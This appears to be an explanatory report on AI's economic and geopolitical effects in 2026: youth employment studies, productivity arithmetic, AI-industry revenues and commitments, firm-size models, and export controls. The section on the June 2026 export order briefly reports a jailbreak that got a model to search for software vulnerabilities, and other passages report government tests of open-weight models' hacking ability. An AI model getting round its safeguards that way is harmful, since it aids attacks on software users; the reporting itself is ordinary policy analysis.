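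Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so 19% is not the share of jobs that have disappeared.

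The gap was 15% a year earlier, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at applying written knowledge, which is much of what a new graduate offers, and worse at replacing what people learn from experience.

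The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it emerged before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. After improvements to the data, estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring still show a gap in the same direction, but they depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation.

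### The dispute over interest rates

In *Looking for the Ladder*, the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) blame the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises for the fall in job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI. They show that these advertisements peaked in March and April 2022, just as the rises began and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023. Few large companies could have reorganised around a chatbot by then, since OpenAI did not offer a business version of ChatGPT until August 2023.

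They also argue that a general hiring slump can look like a problem specific to young workers. If a profession has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every other age group stays the same size, because younger colleagues replace those who age out of it. Advertisements for junior and senior jobs did fall roughly in parallel.

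This explains why a hiring slump would hit the youngest group hardest, but not why hiring fell most in exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the larger fall to the industries these occupations are concentrated in. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional services, industries that Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

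Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, 2026) reply that occupations exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. They also compared young workers at the same firm in the same month, so that anything affecting the whole firm, such as higher borrowing costs, would cancel out. The decline remained, but it became significant only in 2024.

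An effect that begins in 2024 fits the pace of companies' AI adoption much better than one that begins in late 2022. But the sharp turn in late 2022, which made the original charts so striking, must then have had mostly other causes. The strongest evidence for an AI effect is that the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

### Evidence from the Nordic countries

Norway is a good place to look for AI's effect on employment because 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, compared with an EU average of 15%, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*. Hernæs and Kostøl examined all private-sector employment there up to February 2026. They found that employment had grown since October 2022 by 0.1% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed fifth.

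Among Norwegians aged 21 to 30, employment of software developers fell rapidly, much as in the United States. But the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI did no worse overall than the least exposed. Their employment rose by an estimated 2% or so in relative terms, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% loss to a 7% gain. This interval looks too narrow, because employment in exposed occupations had already swung by 11% or more relative to the rest before ChatGPT. When Hernæs and Kostøl ranked occupations by automation instead, a gap among the youngest workers began to open in late 2025, though it was not statistically significant.

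*AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (2026) repeated the American analysis with data on the whole population and found no systematic displacement. Results from Sweden look more like the American ones. Hernæs and Kostøl cite a study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the quarter of Swedish occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 5.5% by early 2025, though the study attributes part of the decline to interest rates.

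*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of actual AI use among 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official pay records. People who took up chatbots already earned more than others before ChatGPT, but up to December 2024 adoption had not noticeably changed their earnings, and the data rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Jobs for young people declined in exposed occupations, but firms that adopted AI were not driving the decline. This is the best evidence that exposure studies can attribute to AI changes that have other causes, at least for the period before agents became useful.

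### How much work uses AI

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on the question asked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of American respondents used language models at work by mid-2025. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite Census Bureau figures in which only 12% of large businesses used AI a few months later. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI to produce goods or services, so a manager may answer no even if half the staff use chatbots to write emails. In Denmark, 41% of workers in exposed occupations used chatbots even where their employer had not encouraged it. Norwegian surveys put the share of firms using AI in 2025 at either 30% or 55%.

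Frequency of use matters more for productivity. In late 2024, 23% of working-age American adults used generative AI for work every week, but only 9% did so every day.

A rough calculation shows how little this should have added to national output so far. Korinek and colleagues' estimate that AI does or assists with 1.4% of human work can be combined with their assumption, in the modest scenario, that each use raises productivity by 35% (0.30 in natural logarithms). With labour receiving 60% of income:

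0.60 × 0.014 × 0.30 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

That is the total gain since AI came into use, not the gain per year. National productivity growth often varies by a percentage point or more from one year to the next, so nobody could detect an effect of this size.

American output per hour grew faster in 2024 and 2025 than its average in the 2010s, but AI use can explain only a small part of that. Firms may have met demand without hiring, which temporarily raises output per worker whether or not they use AI. Investment in equipment also raises output per hour. However, the statistics may miss some of AI's benefits, such as a better-written report at the same price. In Denmark, 85% of AI users spent the time they saved on other tasks, which may benefit employers without increasing sales.

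Some firms appear to save a great deal by replacing labour with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds, from firms' spending, that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with three cents of AI. The paper warns against applying this ratio to the whole economy, and simple arithmetic supports the warning. If all of the roughly $100 billion a year that customers spend on frontier AI replaced labour at that rate, it would already have displaced $3.3 trillion of wages a year, which would be obvious in employment statistics.

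### Building AI and using it

Investment in AI has had a much more visible effect on GDP than the use of AI. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. These categories include many ordinary computers and office software as well as AI data centres. EconoTimes puts the euro area's digital investment at about 3.3% of GDP for the first six months of 2026.

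Furman's figure does not mean that growth would have been close to zero without AI. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and then subtract imports. If an American company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips and servers, GDP rises by $4 billion. Adding up data-centre spending without subtracting imports therefore overstates its contribution. The subtraction is hard to make exactly, because trade statistics do not record which imported machines are for AI, and part of the price of a chip made in Taiwan pays for design work in California. Without the boom, some of the money, workers and electricity would also have gone to other projects.

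Investment also has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. If data-centre spending rises from 2% to 3% of GDP and half of the increase goes on imports, it adds half a percentage point to growth. If spending then stays at 3%, it adds almost nothing the next year, and if it falls back to 2%, it subtracts about half a point.

More and more of this spending depends on borrowing. In late November the Bank of England warned that debt raised for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If one firm in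 the circle runs short of cash, its suppliers and lenders suffer too. The Bank also considered share prices "stretched" on some measures and dependent on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

An economy can depend on building AI without depending much on using it, or the other way round. For now, the American economy depends mainly on building it. If data-centre construction stopped tomorrow, American growth would suffer within months, even though everyone could keep using today's models. If the models stopped working but construction continued, most firms would manage, because AI is involved in so little of their work. Norway, by contrast, uses AI heavily but doesn't make advanced chips. Investors are betting that use will catch up with construction. If it does so too slowly, a financial crisis could follow, even if the technology eventually does everything they hoped.

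### Why large gains in ability have had small effects

The time horizon that METR measures rose about thirtyfold between March 2025 and November 2026. The gap in the ADP data widened only from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would expect such a contrast, because they think AI's effects arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital must retrain staff, rewrite procedures and decide who is responsible for an AI model's mistakes, and a better model does little to speed that up. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended work, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a poor guide to how soon AI can run a department.

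The Danish survey supports them. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied a business version and offered training, 93% of workers used them, more than twice the share at workplaces that did nothing. Workers had much the same models available everywhere, so employers' choices probably explain part of the difference, though employers who favour AI may also attract staff who are keen to use it. About a quarter of the new tasks that AI created involved fitting it into existing work, such as writing rules for its use. Humlum and Vestergaard compare the situation with the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

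Others draw the opposite lesson from the same bottlenecks. If people must still do part of every job, AI's effects stay small until that part becomes very small, and then grow quickly. Amodei has described this stage as one in which AI does 90% of a job and people become ten times as productive by doing only the rest. If AI's share of a job takes no time at all, the arithmetic is:

| Share of the job AI does | Output per worker |
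|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No worker needed |

Going from 90% to 99% automation of a job matters far more than going from zero to 50%. The final step to 100% can also reverse the effect on employment, because a worker who was a hundred times as productive is no longer needed.

Less checking can produce a similar jump. Suppose a task takes a person an hour and checking AI's version takes 40 minutes, so AI saves 20 minutes. If a small improvement in reliability lets the firm check only one result in 20, checking takes an average of two minutes per task and the saving nearly triples to 58 minutes.

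This reasoning holds for a single job, but the whole economy would not necessarily change at once. Jobs would cross the threshold at different times, and licensing laws and cautious clients could still hold back adoption even as models improve. But AI companies have shown that an organisation can change quickly when its work suits the technology. Anthropic, for example, has handed most of its coding to Claude. If new firms can be built around AI, they may not have to wait for older ones to reorganise.

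### What would tell the two views apart

Small effects in 2026 fit both views, so the calm so far does not settle the matter. They do predict different patterns in the next few years:

| What to watch | If organisations set the pace | If effects come abruptly once bottlenecks fall |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with access to the same model | Results differ widely for years, depending on training and reorganisation | Many firms change within months of a new model |
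| Jobs in exposed occupations | Hiring slows and existing staff mostly stay | Layoffs rise, including among experienced staff |
| Tasks left for people | The number falls slowly in most jobs | Some jobs soon have none left |
| Productivity | Rises gradually, several years after adoption | Stays flat, then jumps in particular industries |

Today's data are closer to the middle column. Kaymak finds slower hiring without faster job losses, as do Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and McCrory finds no occupation in which Claude handles every task. The first occupation in which it does would be an important test of the diffusion view, which implies that employment there would hold up rather than collapse.

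Researchers would now notice a sudden change much sooner than in 2023. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) updates the ADP results every month, and Hernæs and Kostøl do the same for Norway. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows unemployment insurance claims, which should reveal layoffs quickly but will miss most graduates who never found a first job. Researchers have much less information on how work is changing inside each job. Iscenko and Curto Millet call data on this a critical missing piece. Without it, a bottleneck could be close to disappearing while employment still looked normal.

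## Which firms and industries gain

Spending on AI is far ahead of its use, so the companies that supply the construction have profited first. Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. That is more than the two leading model developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were together on course to make in a year. Their combined annualised revenue (a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year) was about $100 billion by July, according to Todd's count.

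The gap in profits is wider still:

| Company and quarter | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, to 25 October | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion profit | 67 cents profit |
| Anthropic, to 30 September | $17 billion | $0.6 billion loss | 3 cents loss |
| OpenAI, to 30 September | About $10 billion | About $10.9 billion loss | About $1.09 loss |

Anthropic's figures come from the filing for its share sale, which Nolan describes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI does not publish accounts. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports the revenue it disclosed to investors, and GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) reports its loss.

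Cloud companies buy Nvidia's chips and earn the money back by renting them out, often to developers under contracts that last years. The largest data-centre operators bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products in the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Smaller AI clouds, manufacturers and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

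The gains to firms that use AI are harder to add up. At the rate given in *Payrolls to Prompts*, a business saves 97 cents on each dollar of labour it replaces with AI, and it keeps that saving until its competitors do the same.

### What moves profit from one layer to another

An AI developer's profit depends on its lead over the next-best model, however valuable the work is. Suppose a company pays a person $40 to check a contract, and an AI model can do the job with $2 of computing. A developer with no rivals could charge almost $40. But if a rival's model also costs $2 to run and makes mistakes that cost $8 to correct, the rival can cut its price to $2, bringing the customer's total cost to $10. The first developer then can't charge more than $10. If the rival's model is just as good, both prices fall towards $2.

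The company that buys the service saves $30 or more on each contract. It keeps that saving until its competitors also adopt AI and cut their prices, and then most of it goes to customers. But if chips are scarce, developers bid up the $2 computing cost, and chip and cloud companies take a share of everyone else's gain.

Anthropic blames its third-quarter loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which cost $5 billion and was much more expensive than power under its long-term contracts. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion but would otherwise have risen by about $6 billion, so roughly a tenth of the potential growth went to customers through lower prices and discounts.

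Growth has also slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Its revenue for the whole third quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year, which suggests that sales grew little in August and September, unless the two figures count revenue differently. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that its revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections.

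Slower growth would be a bigger problem for Anthropic than for companies in most industries because it has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. The first sum is slightly more than Anthropic's current annual revenue, and the rest of the money due by 2030 averages about $116 billion a year. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover such commitments, and considers that possible if growth stays exponential.

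Nvidia has made a similar bet. Its commitments to suppliers rose during the quarter from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three times its quarterly revenue. If developers could not pay for the computing they have ordered, the losses would spread to the cloud companies and then to Nvidia. Chipmaking is therefore not the safest part of the industry, even though it earns the largest profits today.

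### Competence and coordination

The firms that gain most from using AI may be existing companies that give it to their staff or new ones that run almost entirely on it. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that the outcome depends on two abilities: competence, which is skill at single tasks such as coding or writing, and coordination, which is the ability to work with others and determines how productive a firm remains as it grows. The three, who all work at Google DeepMind, stress that their results follow from their model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

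Their main example has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers with the opposite scores. The product needs both skills, so the weaker one holds output back. The paper measures competence with the harmonic mean:

Competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder working alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI model that scored 4 at both would outscore each of the twelve people individually but still score lower than a team of them that coordinated equally well. This is one explanation for why AI models have changed the economy so little despite their impressive test results.

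Coordination sets the best size for a firm. A larger firm can divide work more finely, but its members spend more time in meetings and lose more information in handing work over. In the example, output per worker is highest when:

Number of workers = 1.75 / (1 − average coordination) − 1

| Average coordination | Most productive size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (the coders and writers) | 6 |
| 0.90 | About 17 |
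| 0.96 | About 43 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| Above 1 | No limit |

Better competence makes a firm of any size more productive but leaves the best size unchanged. Better coordination raises the best size, slowly at first and then very fast. Once coordination exceeds 1, the second of the paper's two thresholds, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. People cannot coordinate that well because their attention is limited, much of what they know is hard to put into words, and they have their own careers to consider. Copies of one AI model might, since they can share their full working notes.

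### How a small improvement can remove a whole group of firms

Human-only firms can fail well before that threshold. In a version of the example where a person and an AI copy cost the same, the best human team produces 13.8 units per person. The AI scores 4 at both tasks, so it is less competent than the team. With coordination of 0.84, an AI-only firm produces 13.4 units per copy, and the human firms outcompete it. At 0.86 it produces 14.1, and human-only firms close even though tests of coding and writing would show no change in the AI. All twelve specialists lose their jobs at about the same time.

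Jobs disappear more gradually where people and AI already work in the same firm, because the firm replaces a few people at a time as the AI improves.

Once AI's coordination exceeds 1, a firm's survival depends on scale. In a very large market, one giant AI firm produces nearly everything because any smaller competitor has higher costs. Human firms can last in niches too small for the giant's advantage to matter. For example, an accountancy practice serving one town's farmers might continue, while a national payroll company might not.

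AI agents are still a long way from this. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Toby Ord that a group's output grows with its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce only 3 to 5 times as much. The estimate does not count the time a larger group may save. In an earlier study, groups of agents failed at 41–87% of tasks because they misunderstood each other, lost information or failed to check the result. If models are competent but coordinate poorly, firms should be smaller. New companies built around AI do employ 25% fewer people than comparable start-ups, with a lower share of managers and junior staff.

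The model assumes that every firm breaks even, so it can show which firms survive but not which ones grow rich. It also assumes that firms can run as many AI copies as they like at a fixed price. Because chips are scarce today, a giant AI firm would push up the price of computing as it expanded, which would slow its growth and shift part of its advantage to Nvidia and the cloud companies. Imas and colleagues add that regulation and competition between AI providers would probably prevent a single firm from taking everything.

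Hitzig (2025) argues that AI can record knowledge that only people on the spot used to have, which makes it more efficient for a head office to take decisions. That would favour large firms. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, finds that the size of a manager's team stays limited if important decisions always need some of the manager's attention, but has no limit if they need none. Important decisions in hospitals, banks and building firms would presumably still need some attention for as long as the law holds a person responsible.

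### What countries gain by adopting and by producing

Countries that produce AI earn money from chips, data centres and models. The United States dominates model development and chip design, while Europe's strongest position is ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. China is building its own supply, and Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing there in its sales forecast for the next quarter. Countries that adopt AI gain by making other products better or more cheaply, which requires good access to models but not producing them. China's manufacturers can use Chinese open-weight models, which are some months behind the most advanced models.

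Suppose a machine-tool maker spends €15 of every €100 on design, paperwork and customer service. If AI halves that part, the machine costs 7.5% less to make. The firm could then win many export orders from a rival that has not adopted AI, but the advantage lasts only until the rival catches up. The other €85 changes little while AI remains weak at physical work. Early adoption is therefore worth more to a maker of complicated, custom-designed equipment than to a maker of simple parts.

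Norway and the United States seem to have a head start, since workers there use generative AI much more than the EU average, though the surveys are not strictly comparable. Higher use does not show that their exporters have won business from slower rivals. Governments may find it more helpful that Danish workers use chatbots more where employers encourage it, which suggests that a country can raise adoption without building a frontier model.

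Economies that export office services, such as India and the Philippines, are in a harder position because AI can reduce the advantage of their lower wages, even if their workers adopt it as fast as anyone. Suppose an insurance claim takes an hour to process, and the work costs $40 an hour in Chicago and $10 in Manila. Sending it abroad saves $30. If AI does nine tenths of the work, the remaining six minutes cost $4 in Chicago and $1 in Manila, so the saving shrinks to $3, which may be less than the cost of managing a supplier abroad.

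Whether a supplier gains also depends on how it is paid. A supplier paid by the hour loses revenue as soon as AI shortens the work, whereas one paid per claim processed keeps the saving until the client renegotiates. Lower prices could also bring exporters new clients who could not afford the service before.

The best early evidence comes from online freelance platforms, where clients buy much the same kind of remote work. Imas and colleagues cite studies which found that the number of jobs and freelancers' earnings fell after generative AI arrived, while the remaining jobs became more complex. They attribute this to solo work needing little coordination. A large outsourcing company that manages thousands of staff and knows its client's systems should be better protected than a freelancer, at least until AI agents learn to coordinate. Its employees could still lose out, since Imas expects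 AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure.

### If frontier ability levels off, or keeps rising

If the best models stop improving, competitors will catch up and prices will fall towards the cost of computing. Developers would then earn little on each task, and Anthropic would struggle to meet its spending commitments. Nvidia would lose sales if training runs stopped growing, although wider use of cheap models could offset some of the loss. Firms that had learned to use AI well would gain most, followed by their customers. Countries whose firms reorganised well would gain more than others, which would favour places like Norway. India's service companies would have time to move into more complex work.

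If AI keeps improving, firms will lose money by falling months behind. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why the gains from a better model can come in jumps. A firm saves most when AI can carry out several steps in a row without a person in between. If a model can do every step of a ten-step process except the fifth, someone must check the work halfway through and pass it on. A slightly better model that can also do the fifth step can run the whole process alone. A firm using it could undercut rivals whose model is only a little worse.

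AI developers always have first access to their models. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Their concern was safety, but keeping models internal could also bring a commercial advantage. At METR's latest rate of progress, a developer that held back each model for six months would have one that could handle tasks about three times as long as its customers' models could. It could use the better model to improve its next one, or to compete with its customers by selling finished software or drug designs. In the contract example, a developer that faces strong rivals earns little more than $2 for each check, whereas a law firm that owned the only good model could charge close to $40.

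To collect that money, though, the developer would need clients, licences and people to take responsibility for mistakes, which most AI companies lack outside software. It also can't serve paying customers with the chips it uses internally. Anthropic has $69.8 billion to pay by September 2027, so it can hardly afford to stop selling. It could more easily sell its previous model while using the newest one itself, and customers would struggle to distinguish this from an ordinary delay for safety testing.

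## How AI capability changes bargaining power among states

Few AI developers can afford to withhold their best model for long, but a government can order them to withhold it from foreign users. Countries whose firms and armed forces rely on foreign models would then have to bargain for access, and how much they had to concede would depend largely on what they could use instead.

### The price of access

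Suppose frontier AI is worth 10 units a year to a country, and the best model it could use without a deal is worth 6, so a deal gains it 4. If the country and the supplier split that gain equally and the supplier has no other buyer, the country concedes 2. It might do so by paying money, dropping a tax on foreign technology companies or hosting a military base. If frontier AI then improves to be worth 20, while the best model available without a deal drops to 3, the gain is 17 and the country concedes 8.5.

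The alternatives to using the latest AI models can get worse over time, even though older models still work as well as they did. A bank that has dismissed most of its programmers can't easily go back to working without AI, and last year's software defences may fail against attackers who have this year's models.

The supplier may also have other buyers for its scarce computing power, which raises the price, and the country may own something the supplier needs, which lowers it. With an equal split:

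Concession = ½ × (frontier AI − fallback + supplier's other offer − supplier's loss if the country withholds what it owns)

| Frontier AI | Fallback | Supplier's other offer | Supplier's loss | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 6 |

A country that concedes 8.5 out of 20 keeps 11.5, which is more than the 8 it kept when it conceded only 2 out of 10. A country can therefore get richer as it becomes more dependent, so governments can easily drift into dependence. The equal split is only a convention, and in practice the side that can hold out longer without a deal gets more than half.

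### How far behind the fallback is

For most countries, the natural fallback is an open-weight model, which they can download and run themselves. The best ones are Chinese. According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every model at the frontier of its general index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. It finds that open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of only four months since January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

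In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The same month, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had found a performance gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. Both findings can be right, because a few points on a test can take months to gain.

In July, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in one popular ranking at a 40% lower price, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who concluded that China had caught up. In October, Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts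 with open weights leadership* (2026).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first public closed model to match or beat its score and counts the days since. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177.

Lags of this kind depend partly on when models are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the frontier moves in jumps, so it usually skips over a given score. Counting from the first model above that score understates the lag, and counting from the last model below it overstates the lag. Raschka counts from the model above, so the figure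 of 93 days is probably a little low. The figure also compares only public models, and the American companies have stronger ones in house.

The same lead in months gives a bigger advantage when AI improves faster. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found in November, AI with a seven-month lead can complete tasks nearly four times as long as its rival can (2^(7/3.6) ≈ 3.8). If the length doubles every seven months, the same lead allows tasks twice as long.

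| Estimate | Lag | Ratio of task lengths, doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April | 8 months | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | 177 days | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models in 2026 | 4 months | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 1.8 | 1.4 |

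The last two columns are illustrations, since most of these lags come from general indexes and not from METR's tasks.

The gap has been wider in some fields that matter to governments. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found recent open-weight models four to seven months behind at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. But Kimi K3 did much worse than its general scores implied when AISI and CAISI tested it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the program, whereas the best American models did so about half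 the time.

That weakness did not last. The Next Web reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test where Kimi K3 had scored 33%.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to access to them. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after it released Fable 5.

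The reported cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Amazon had found one that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models gave just as much help. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and access returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had built a system to block such attempts and had reportedly agreed to work with the government on future releases. OpenAI had also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

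Foreign users lost little, because older Claude models stayed available and nobody had reorganised a business around a three-day-old model. A similar letter sent a year after a country's banks and hospitals had adopted the model would do far more damage. The US government said its aim was security, and the order affected Americans as well as foreigners. But it showed foreign customers that one letter from an American official could end their access within hours.

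Such orders also hurt the United States by making the alternatives more attractive. Lauryn Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the United States, which has bet on frontier models, may be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. Jeffrey Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, argues that China is aiming for models that are cheap and good enough for mass adoption, which would reduce profits on premium models. Customers who switch have a better fallback the next time Washington threatens to cut off access.

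### Chips, rare earths and China's draft controls

American controls on advanced chips for China took effect on 7 October 2022, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). They work much more slowly than a ban on access to a model, because China keeps the chips it already has and is limited only in how fast it can add more. They also cost Nvidia and other American companies sales.

China can retaliate by withholding rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Its restrictions on exporting them have already drawn American countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *China's Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026). Stockpiles delay the effect, but even a motor factory with excellent software has to stop when it runs out of magnets.

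On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. The bans would cover core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, as well as AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

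The restrictions would reach much further. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that they would apply to the core technology of any large model that meets one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 would be covered because it exceeds the parameter threshold, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would be covered because it ranks in the top ten.

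China's draft would do little to restrict the published version of either model, because it exempts technology that is already public. It also leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would mainly restrict sales of the underlying technology and the installation of unpublished models abroad. The American order in June, by contrast, cut off the use of a model that never left Anthropic's control.

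Rong traces the policy partly to the case of Manus, the company whose agent led the first tests on freelance projects. Manus developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, China's government ordered the parties to undo the deal, and by August Manus was independent again.

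Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that officials present the draft controls as routine and say they do not target any country. Their effect on other countries will depend on future models, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, but Beijing could use a licensing system to delay or stop the next release.

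### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Anthropic had earlier accused one of the six, Alibaba, of using almost 29 million exchanges with Claude to extract its abilities, according to the Center for AI Safety.

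According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that in October China's commerce ministry objected to American sanctions over stolen trade secrets and attributed Chinese companies' progress to basic research and sustained investment.

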